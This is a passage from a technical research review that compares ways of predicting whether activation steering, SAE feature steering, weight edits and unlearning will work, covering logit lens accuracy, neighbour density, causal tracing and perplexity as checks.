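The floor is still useful for ruling out families. On Gemma-2-2B, no family with a peak lens accuracy below 0.1 had a steering effect above 0.024, so discarding those families would have lost little. Above 0.1, the predictor is less reliable. Billa discusses two exceptions. For even and odd numbers, lens accuracy peaked at 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. More than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd" in C(d), so the steering vector did not point at the target.

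The other exception, "he" and "she", may not be one, because Billa's paper gives two values for its steering effect. The full list of families gives 0.151, the third largest of all, while the discussion gives 0.012. Only 0.151 reproduces the correlation of 0.52 above the floor. With 0.012, the correlation would be about 0.14. The discussion explains the smaller value by saying that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But that probability could still rise by 0.6, three times the largest effect in any controlled family on this model. "Plant" against "animal" is a clearer failure in the full list, with the second-highest lens accuracy (0.49) and an effect of only 0.038.

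### Steering where the lens finds nothing

All of these tests used single-token answers, which suit the logit lens. Billa also steered refusal in a small Llama model. Refusal has no single correct token, so the predictor there was how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. The steering effect and the predictor rose together with depth (ρ = 0.945 over eight layers). This result supports using separation measures to choose a layer, but it does not test lens accuracy.

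*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports cases where steering worked even though the logit lens did not reveal the answer. Nadaf had expected steering to fail in such cases. The study used function vectors, which are the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Adding such a vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model do the task, such as giving a country's capital. The study tested 12 tasks on each of six models, for 72 combinations. The lens passed if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10 per cent of prompts at some layer, and steering passed if its accuracy was above 10 per cent.

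The lens and steering both passed in 58 combinations, only the lens passed in 3, only steering passed in 10, and neither passed in 1. Using the lens as a triage test would have ruled out 11 combinations, including 10 where steering worked by Nadaf's count. The most striking case was capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88 per cent accuracy and the lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6 per cent.

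That 5.6 per cent is surprisingly low, because in the same model Billa's lens ranked the correct token first for 68 per cent of geography prompts, many of them about capitals. Billa also had to correct the lens measurement for Mistral, whose tokenizer splits digits in a way that made the code look for the wrong token. A similar mismatch could explain part of Nadaf's gap and is worth ruling out. One of the ten cases, naming the category of a thing in the base Llama model, is also doubtful because Nadaf elsewhere gives it a steered accuracy of 0.085, below the study's own threshold.

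The evidence about layers is harder to dismiss because it includes tasks on which the lens works. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama, the best layer for steering was about 14 on average, but answers first became readable through the lens at layer 24, so steering at the lens's peak would have been much too late. This is probably because a function vector starts a task whose answer depends on the prompt, whereas Billa's vectors push the model towards one particular token. The model would then need its remaining layers to work out the answer. Honesty and refusal are probably closer to the function vector tasks, since no single token expresses them.

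Nadaf also found that the unsteered model's accuracy on a task correlated with its steered accuracy at r = 0.72 to 0.87. Steered accuracy includes whatever the model could already do without steering, which inflates the correlation. Still, unsteered accuracy is even easier to measure than lens accuracy, so a fair test of lens accuracy would show how much it improves on predictions from unsteered accuracy alone.

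### Crowded neighbourhoods of SAE features

Each SAE feature needs its own steering strength. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's weights alone could show which features respond to a small push. Their main predictor is neighbour density:

density(f) = average cosine similarity between feature f's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours

They also tried a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour. Pushing along one direction also pushes partly along similar ones. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of strength 5 along one moves the activation by 2 along the other. A feature whose close neighbours promote the same behaviour should therefore need less strength than an isolated one.

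They tested refusal. For each feature, they generated answers to 100 prompts from a safety benchmark at eight strengths between 0.25 and 20, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. A negative correlation means that crowded features needed less strength.

| Model and layer | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold | ρ without them | ρ with them |
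|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | — | −0.125 | −0.149 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | −0.220 | −0.220 |

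The headline figure of −0.546 is the strongest result across these conditions. The relationship was weaker on Llama, where similarity to the nearest neighbour was a slightly better predictor at layer 15 (−0.266), and it faded at the deepest layer they tested in each Gemma model. Much of the steered text was incoherent at layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, so they left that condition out of their main conclusions.

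The last column is more relevant to someone choosing features, because they can't know beforehand which ones will never respond. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma, including the unresponsive features more than halves the correlation.

Density also gave no usable estimate of the strength itself. Khan and colleagues measured this with cross-validated R², the share of variation a fitted model explains in cases left out of the fitting. An R² of zero means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse. R² was between −0.005 and 0.068 in four Gemma conditions, one of them with a larger SAE, and −0.698 at layer 36 of the larger model. Khan and colleagues attribute these results to the coarse set of strengths. At layer 20 of the smaller model, 87 of the 88 responsive features needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Density was better at separating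 features that needed at most 3 from those that needed more, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.82, but this again left out the unresponsive features.

Khan and colleagues' method also still requires some intervention runs. Before computing density, they picked features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral ones, then forced each feature on and discarded those that hardly changed the model's output. They took this filter from *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), which found that features whose associated tokens match their effect on the generated text steer much better than features that only activate on relevant text. The correlations were therefore measured on features that had already passed a small causal test, and they may not hold for a whole dictionary.

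The measure of refusal was also crude. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". In a check of 160 answers, its precision was 97.9 per cent but its recall was only 57.5 per cent, so it missed more than two in five refusals, mostly ones in softer wording. Khan and colleagues argue that these errors weaken the measured relationship and that the true one is probably stronger. That holds if the misses are unrelated to density. But Khan and colleagues also found that the easily steered features had neighbours more closely aligned with refusal. Such features might produce more of the stock phrases that the program searches for, in which case it would exaggerate the relationship.

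On Qwen3-8B, the relationship had the opposite sign across all 113 features, with crowded features harder to steer (ρ = 0.275). Among the responsive features, there was no relationship. An engineer who applied the Gemma rule would have tested the wrong features first. Khan and colleagues suggest that the Qwen SAE's training made its directions more uniform.

Their explanation suggests that steering crowded features could also disturb other behaviour, because a push that activates helpful neighbours could activate unwanted ones too, but they did not test this. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured side effects for 300 features in each of four models. In GPT-2-small, steering a more crowded feature tended to change more of the other features at a later layer (ρ = 0.466). If the same is true in the larger Gemma, choosing features by density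 would reduce the steering strength needed but cause more side effects. Nobody has yet measured both effects on the same features.

Duan also used a more demanding test than a correlation. In each model, Duan fitted a formula to several easily computed statistics of some features, used it to predict which of the remaining features would be cleanest and messiest, and steered both groups on new texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be clean disturbed 0.209 other features per unit of effect, compared with 0.281 for the messy group, but their effects were no more consistent from text to text. In Gemma-2-2B, the clean group disturbed only slightly fewer features than the messy group, 0.433 compared with 0.450.

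### Reading the first steered tokens

Fan and colleagues predict the outcome of steering from the first few steered tokens. They trained and tested their predictor on their 1.4 million responses covering 150 concepts, with each response labelled as steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly.

For each combination of prompt, concept and strength, their method generates the first six tokens with steering on. It then feeds the same tokens through the model with steering off. Both runs process identical text, so any difference between their activations comes from the vector. The method compares the two runs at four token positions and seven layers, using quantities such as

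alignment of the change = cosine of the angle between (steered activation − unsteered activation) and the steering vector

This shows whether the change caused by the intervention still points in the intended direction several layers later. Other quantities measure the size of the change and how it develops from token to token. A set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, predicts the outcome from all of these quantities.

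They scored the forecasts with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of forecasts of that outcome that were right) and recall (the share of actual cases that were forecast). Averaging over outcomes makes the relatively rare successes count as much as the common failures. With difference-of-means vectors, the method scored about 0.80 on new combinations of concepts and prompts seen in training, and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 unseen concepts. With probe-based vectors, it scored 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen concepts.

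Some of that accuracy comes from the length of the vector and the steering strength, which are known without generating any text. A version that used only these two scored 0.52 to 0.64 on unseen concepts with difference-of-means vectors, so the activations added 0.08 to 0.17. The full method caught 87 to 93 per cent of the cases where steering was too strong, but mistook 20 to 37 per cent of successes for steering that was too weak. It would therefore often reject a working strength if it were used as the final test.

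Fan and colleagues used the method for triage, where such mistakes matter less. For each prompt and concept, the method ranked 45 possible strengths by their predicted chance of success. A language model then graded full responses in that order, up to 20 of them, and the search stopped at the first success. This found a working strength about 98 per cent as often as trying all 45, while generating about 11 per cent as many tokens. It used about 40 per cent as many tokens as a simpler search that starts at the lowest strength and stops at the first success.

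The forecast comes too late for some of the decisions that Billa's and Khan's predictors can help with. It needs a finished steering vector, a chosen layer and six steered tokens for every prompt and strength, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether to build the vector. But it is specific to each prompt and strength, whereas peak lens accuracy gives one number per concept and density gives one per feature. Each forecast takes little compute, but the labelled responses needed beforehand took about a day and a half to generate on 15 GPUs for each pair of model and steering method.

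## Localisation and perplexity as predictors for weight edits

Someone who edits a model's weights has to choose which layer to change and then check whether the edit damaged the rest of the model. Researchers have used causal tracing to choose the layer and perplexity to detect the damage. Causal tracing is a form of localisation, the search for the parts of a model that hold a fact or produce a behaviour. Perplexity measures how well the edited model predicts ordinary text.

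### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records the activations at every token and layer. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
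3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

If restoring one layer raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, that layer's tracing effect would be 0.5. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the information about the Space Needle is. Restoring a single layer usually has too small an effect to see, so researchers restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, which makes the map less precise.

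In the experiments behind ROME, the tracing effects were largest, on average, at the last token of the subject, in the MLPs of the early and middle layers. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) It is natural to infer that these layers store the fact and are therefore the ones to edit. For this reason, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, and its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers in the same region. Researchers still choose layers this way. For example, *Moir* (2026) edits whichever block of neighbouring layers has the largest total tracing effect in each model.

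### Testing the inference fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false replacements. They traced each fact, then used ROME to overwrite it at layers spread through the model, and measured how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved:

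rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If the inference were right, edits would work better at layers where the fact had a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

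We can probably learn little about layers in general from the 94.7 per cent. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from failures at the last layer. Tracing had little to predict at the other layers because nearly every edit there succeeded. But tracing also did poorly on paraphrased prompts, where there was more to explain. The choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance in ROME's scores on those prompts, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

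Hase and colleagues then asked whether tracing might suit other kinds of edit. They defined four more editing problems and tried all five with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

| Editing problem | Goal | Variance explained by layer alone, across methods | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Replace the true answer with a false one | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
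| Tracing reversal | Replace the true answer with the one the model gives under noise | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the model give the true answer despite the noise | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing is the one partial exception. It puts the model in the same situation as causal tracing, with a noised subject and the true answer as the target. With fine-tuning, tracing added 2.7 points for edits to one layer and 3.2 for edits to five. The layer number still predicted success much better than the tracing effect did, and nobody needs such an edit in practice.

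The main result held for GPT-2-XL, for a second dataset and for a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing took longer than testing the edits directly. On one GPU, tracing the 652 facts took about twelve hours, while editing all of them at eight layers with one method took about eight hours.

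### Why a correct map can be a poor guide

The tracing results could still be correct, because finding activations that carry enough information to restore the old answer is a different task from finding where a change will produce a new one.

A simplified model shows how causal tracing can correctly locate a fact without predicting which layers can be edited. Suppose each layer adds points to the scores of possible answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. Layer 5 adds 6 points to "Seattle" and layer 12 adds nothing. In the corrupted run, restoring layer 5 brings "Seattle" back and restoring layer 12 does not, so tracing correctly picks out layer 5. But an edit that makes either layer add 10 points to "Paris" changes the answer to "Paris". ROME searches for whatever output vector produces the new answer, so it doesn't matter whether the layer held the old one.

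Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They leave it as a hypothesis, partly because later layers need the right kind of input from earlier ones, which makes it surprising that edits work at so many layers.

The map can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. ROME has to edit one layer, but in these few examples tracing gives three candidates for the same fact.

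### Later tests of localisation

Editors usually choose layers once for a whole model, so it also matters whether average tracing effects match average edit success. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the two in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and measured how often the edits worked. The rank correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream.

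In Dream, edits also worked well at many later layers where the tracing effect was small. An engineer who followed the tracing results would have found usable layers but wrongly ruled out others. Park and Jo used the editing results to choose their layers.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little difference in basic edit success on the multimodal model Gemma 3, with scores of 94.77 for always editing the last three layers and 95.22 for editing the layers identified by tracing. Editing the traced layers scored higher on fine-grained generalisation (75.01 against 70.90) but lower on fine-grained locality (17.43 against 19.83), which measures how well edits leave other knowledge unchanged.

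Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse question, whether an intervention's success at some location shows that the behaviour resides there. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They used probes to select the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with difference-of-means vectors made answers more truthful and informative than steering random heads did.

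They then trained the best intervention they could find at each set of heads, instead of using the difference of means. With this method, 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training the whole model. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, 5 worked as well as the full set.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for localisation. Probe accuracy helped to choose heads for the simple vectors but stopped helping once Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention. They suggest that it may have helped at first because the probes and the vectors came from the same activations. A predictor that works for one intervention method may therefore fail for a better method at the same locations.

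### Localisation for unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as personal data or instructions for making weapons. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) first compared three localisation methods with random choice. Each method selected 10 per cent of the vectors in the MLPs' output matrices, and unlearning could change only those. On both models tested, randomly chosen vectors gave a better balance between forgetting the target and keeping other knowledge, although localisation ought to help more when the aim is to delete something the model already stores.

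The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones. They trained new facts into a random 10 per cent of the vectors and left all other weights unchanged. They then tried to remove the facts by updating either those vectors or an equally large random set of other vectors. Perfect localisation gave no measurable advantage. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average trade-off scores differed by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

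Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar design in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights and gave one unlearning method, the oracle, access to only those weights. They measured precision by how well the size or direction of each weight's change identified the weights that held the details. For email addresses in the smaller model, the oracle's AUROC was 0.915, while existing methods were close to chance. SimNPO, an existing method with an AUROC of 0.515, suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle.

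The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses by fine-tuning each model on other people's details, then prompting it 200 times for each supposedly forgotten person. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, and two methods that rely on localisation leaked many. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle.

These results can be compatible, because Lee and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge could return after further training. That test is more relevant for dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download and fine-tune. But the oracle also used a different training objective from the existing methods, so a cleaner comparison would apply the same objective to a random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did, and then attack both models. The oracle also does not make causal tracing a better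 predictor, because the oracle relies on knowing where the researchers put the information.

Tracing did help in *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removed knowledge of people's identities from models that process images and text. Updating the MLP layers with the strongest tracing effects removed a substantial amount of this knowledge and left the rest largely intact. Updating random layers, or those with the weakest effects, removed it only with severe damage elsewhere. The attention components also had a strong tracing peak, but updating them removed very little. Tracing was useful here for choosing among MLP layers, but it would have been misleading for choosing between MLPs and attention.

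Other localisation methods may do better. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that unlearning and editing results differ greatly between localisation methods. The paper's 2024 version proposes editing where the model looks up a fact rather than where it later extracts the answer, because an attacker may find another way to extract whatever remains. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the rest of the model's knowledge. With the data and algorithms held constant, models with less overlap forgot the target with less collateral damage under all three algorithms tested.

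### Perplexity as a warning of damage

Researchers calculate perplexity from the probabilities that the model gives to a text's tokens:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Lower values are better. Perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, using models that split it into tokens in the same way.

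The probability a model assigns to a new fact before an edit can help predict whether the edit will work. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) found that edits worked less well when this probability was low. The probability of the old fact was not significantly related to success, which fits the finding that an edit depends little on how the model stored the old answer.

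Perplexity is more commonly used after the edit, as a surrogate endpoint for the model's general abilities. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit could ruin a model. After they edited GPT-J to state that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, it could no longer write coherent text. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so they proposed measuring perplexity on as few as 50 human-written sentences.

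To check the idea, they produced 23 edited versions of each of three models. For each model, 20 versions had perplexities spread between the original value and about 1,000, and the other three had far higher perplexities, up to about 50,000. Performance fell as perplexity rose, and the rank correlation was significant (p < 0.01) for every task. The correlation was weaker for two question-answering tasks, where scores soon fell to the level of guessing and could not drop further as perplexity rose.

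Yang and colleagues then used a perplexity threshold of 1,000 to search CounterFact for harmful edits. Single ROME edits pushed GPT-2-XL over the threshold in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21. CounterFact has 21,919 statements, so collapses were rare and average scores could easily hide them. The usual check for side effects, which tests whether the answers to a few unrelated questions have changed, could also miss them. One edited GPT-2-XL passed that check perfectly despite a perplexity of 6,275 and near-chance accuracy on a test of physical common sense. Another failed the check completely, though the edit barely changed its perplexity or accuracy.

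This is good evidence that very high perplexity signals a broken model, but weaker evidence about moderate increases, because the 23 versions covered such a wide range by design. In another experiment, 107 ordinary MEMIT edits raised Llama 2's perplexity from 37 to 100, a tenth of the threshold. The model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 0.186 to 0.012. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for detecting drastic changes.

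*Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) warns against measuring perplexity on the edited model's own output, because damaged models often repeat themselves and repetitive text is easy to predict. Fixed human-written sentences avoid this problem.

A later test shows how little we can sometimes infer from a moderate rise in perplexity. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in a row to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The methods included MEMIT, a later variant called AlphaEdit, and a cautious form of fine-tuning. Anand measured perplexity, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU (where guessing gives 0.25), and accuracy on questions about unedited facts when the model received one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document.

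| Model | Perplexity | MMLU | Accuracy with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.80 | 0.6275 | 0.592 |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 0.6050 | 0.454 |
| Cautious fine-tuning | 28.96 | 0.6275 | 0.471 |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 0.2750 | 0.029 |

Cautious fine-tuning and AlphaEdit produced models with nearly the same perplexity, but one model's MMLU accuracy was unchanged and the other's was close to chance. All four models would have passed a perplexity threshold of 1,000, and no lower threshold could usefully separate 28.96 from 30.70. MEMIT raised perplexity by only 17 per cent, yet the model became much worse at judging which document to believe. That test was deliberately harsh, with conflicting evidence in every question, so the losses may be smaller in ordinary use. AlphaEdit's success rate on the edited facts stayed at 100 per cent.

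Some developers now report perplexity together with other tests. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, along with scores on six tasks that include coding, science and following instructions. Tasks like these would probably have detected AlphaEdit's collapse in Anand's experiment, but they could still miss the loss of judgement about conflicting documents after MEMIT edits.

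## Choosing the outcome a predictor is checked against

After 1,000 MEMIT edits, Anand's model still had a low perplexity, but it had become much worse at judging conflicting documents. An engineer who defined damage as a rise in perplexity would have missed this. Similarly, "success" in steering research can mean a shift between two scores inside the model, a change in what the model writes, or a change in one behaviour without affecting others. A predictor of one of these may be useless for predicting the other two.

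### The slope of a logit difference

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) defined steerability as the slope of the average logit difference against steering strength, and Bhattarai and Alhanai later used this definition. Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat on 40 sets of two-option questions, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

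They preferred logit differences to probabilities because logit differences should respond more linearly to a change in the activations. This makes the slope easier to fit, but the same slope can correspond to very different changes in the model's answers, depending on where the logit difference starts. If steering raises the logit difference from −6 to −4, the probability of the desired answer rather than the other one rises from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, so the model still almost never gives it. Raising the difference from −1 to 1 increases that probability from 27 to 73 per cent.

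The average can also hide questions on which steering moves the logit difference the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on the other four. The average change is +1.4, the same as for a vector that raises the difference by 1.4 on all ten. In several of the datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

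The answer format caused part of this. The researchers had randomised which letter marked the desired answer, but many vectors still steered better towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering towards "Yes" was usually easier. In some datasets these two biases explained a large part of the variation between questions. Free text has no answer letters, so a predictor that forecasts this part of the slope would not help there.

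Newer studies still find many inputs that steer badly. Braun and colleagues found reversals on about a third of questions. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, which would count as a success by that measure, even though many of the resulting completions were incoherent or off-topic.

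In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues used a stricter test on free text. They built vectors for 67 behaviours and accepted a vector only if it moved its behaviour significantly in the right direction on at least one of six kinds of prompt, and significantly in the wrong direction on none. Between 47 and 52 vectors passed, depending on the model. This test would reject a vector that works on coding questions but has the opposite effect on emotional ones, while a test based on the average effect across all six kinds of prompt might accept it.

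### From answer scores to finished text

Billa's outcome is the rise in the probability of one target token, which is closer to behaviour than a logit difference because it takes every competing token into account. But it covers only the next token, and it leaves out what the vector does to other prompts. Billa therefore also measured efficiency:

efficiency = rise in the target's probability / change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts

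The change in the denominator is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. On three models, peak lens accuracy correlated with the largest steering effect at ρ = 0.86, but with efficiency at only 0.63 to 0.65. The predictor was the same, so the drop comes from the new outcome. A weakness of efficiency is that it is about zero both for a vector that does nothing and for one that misses its target but disrupts everything else.

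A predictor could also rank interventions well on one outcome scale and poorly on another. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, divides each gain by the room left for improvement. An increase in accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent therefore counts as 0.5 and an increase from 20 to 25 per cent counts as 0.06, although both are gains of five percentage points.

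The gap between multiple-choice results and free text is harder to correct for. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered seven behaviours in four models and found that gains on one set of multiple-choice questions closely matched the ranking of gains on new questions of the same kind (ρ = 0.945). Tan and colleagues added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and steerability with and without these instructions correlated at 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. When Raj tested sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in free text, the effects carried over unevenly. A multiple-choice outcome can therefore be very repeatable and still be a poor guide to the text users will read.

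Steering can make free text incoherent, and studies differ in how they account for this. Fan and colleagues made coherence part of success, so their predictor also has to forecast when steering will ruin the text. Ong and colleagues instead used coherence to limit the steering strength, excluding strengths at which the steered text became too repetitive or its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by more than 20 per cent. These limits give cleaner measurements of behaviour, but a predictor tested only within them has not been tested on forecasting incoherence.

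Raj's main outcome also includes damage to other abilities. For each vector, Raj chose the strength with the largest gain in behaviour among those that kept losses on three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag) within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The chosen intervention passed if, on new questions, the gain was reliably above zero and the lower confidence limit for each benchmark stayed within the budget. With a 1-point budget, 37.5 per cent of the chosen interventions passed, compared with 72.7 per cent with a 3-point budget and 76.8 per cent with a 5-point budget.

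The low figure for the 1-point budget is partly due to the size of the benchmarks. If steering changed the correctness of 5 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, sampling error alone would put the lower limit about one point below zero, so a harmless vector could fail. Some of the vectors that passed damaged abilities that the three benchmarks do not cover.

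| Outcome | Used by | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the average logit difference | Tan and colleagues; Bhattarai and Alhanai | Reversals on single questions; whether the answer changes |
| Rise in one token's probability | Billa | Everything after the next token |
| Grade for the behaviour in free text | Bas and Novak; Ong and colleagues | Errors by the grader |
| Text that is coherent and shows the concept | Fan and colleagues | Changes in other behaviours |
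| Gain within a limit on lost abilities | Raj | Harm outside the chosen benchmarks |

### When the outcome contains the predictor

The highest correlations in this field come from *The Geometric Canary* (April 2026), in which Prashant Raju reports ρ between 0.89 and 0.97 for predicting the steerability of embedding models. But Raju measures steerability by how much a probe's accuracy falls after a shift in the embeddings, without having a model generate any text.

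Raju took a set of labelled sentences, such as positive and negative film reviews, and measured the distance between every pair of embeddings. The main predictor is the rank correlation between these distances and whether the labels in each pair differ. It is high when sentences with the same label lie closer together than sentences with different labels.

To measure the outcome, Raju used other sentences with the same kind of labels:

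1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the embedding.
2. Take the direction the probe relies on, and shift every test embedding along it by amounts between −2 and 2.
3. Record the largest fall in the probe's accuracy.

How well the classes separate affects both the predictor and this outcome. Suppose the two classes are equally common. A large enough shift carries every embedding to the same side of the probe's boundary, so the probe gives every sentence the same label and is right half the time. The largest possible fall is then roughly

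starting accuracy − 50 per cent

Models with well-separated classes score highly on the predictor, and their probes are also more accurate, so they have more accuracy to lose. A probe that starts at 95 per cent can lose 45 points before it reaches chance at 50 per cent, while one that starts at 60 per cent can lose only 10. The predictor would therefore correlate somewhat with the accuracy drop even if separation had no bearing on whether anyone could control a model's behaviour.

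If this explanation is right, an ordinary measure of separation should do nearly as well, and the Fisher discriminant does. Much like d′, it compares the distance between class means with the spread within the classes.

| Test | Models | Raju's predictor | Fisher discriminant | Raju's predictor, controlling for separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences about sentiment | 69 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.665 |
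| Film reviews (SST-2) | 35 | 0.962 | 0.885 | 0.764 |
| Logical relations between sentences (MNLI) | 35 | 0.974 | 0.952 | 0.620 |

Raju replies with the partial correlations in the last column, which control for the Fisher discriminant and a second measure of separation, the silhouette score. Raju's predictor still correlates substantially with the outcome, so it contains information that those two measures lack. However, the controls do not include the probe's starting accuracy, which limits how far accuracy can fall. Correlating the outcome with starting accuracy alone would be a simple check on how much of the result comes from that limit.

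Raju also ran two controls. The first measured the predictor and the outcome on separate sentences, so quirks of a shared sample can't explain the correlation. The overlap described above remains, because a model that separates one half of the sentences well will usually separate the other half well too. The second shuffled the labels, and the predictor fell to about zero, as it should.

Raju also compared the probe's direction with random ones. Shifting along the probe's direction lowered accuracy 10.8 times as much as shifting along random directions on the artificial sentences, 2.7 times as much on film reviews, and only 1.3 times as much on MNLI. The highest correlation, 0.974, comes from MNLI, where random shifts lowered accuracy nearly as much as the intended ones, so it is hard to interpret the drop in accuracy there as control of the model.

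Raju lists the restriction to sentence embeddings as a limitation. Testing whether the predictor works for steering in the usual sense would require computing it on a chat model's activations, steering the model and grading what it writes.

### Side effects need their own predictor

A single number can forecast a vector's intended effect, but the vector also has a separate side effect on each of the other behaviours, increasing some and decreasing others. Ong and colleagues measured these side effects in three models by steering each accepted behaviour and having a language model grade the answers on all 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairings of a steered behaviour with another behaviour showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale.

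Cosine similarity between two steering vectors predicted side effects poorly, explaining only 23 per cent of the variation in its best form. One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs, so any symmetric measure must get the sign of one effect wrong. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also did not help predict its effect on refusal. Raj also found that similarity between vectors only modestly predicted how steering one behaviour affects another.

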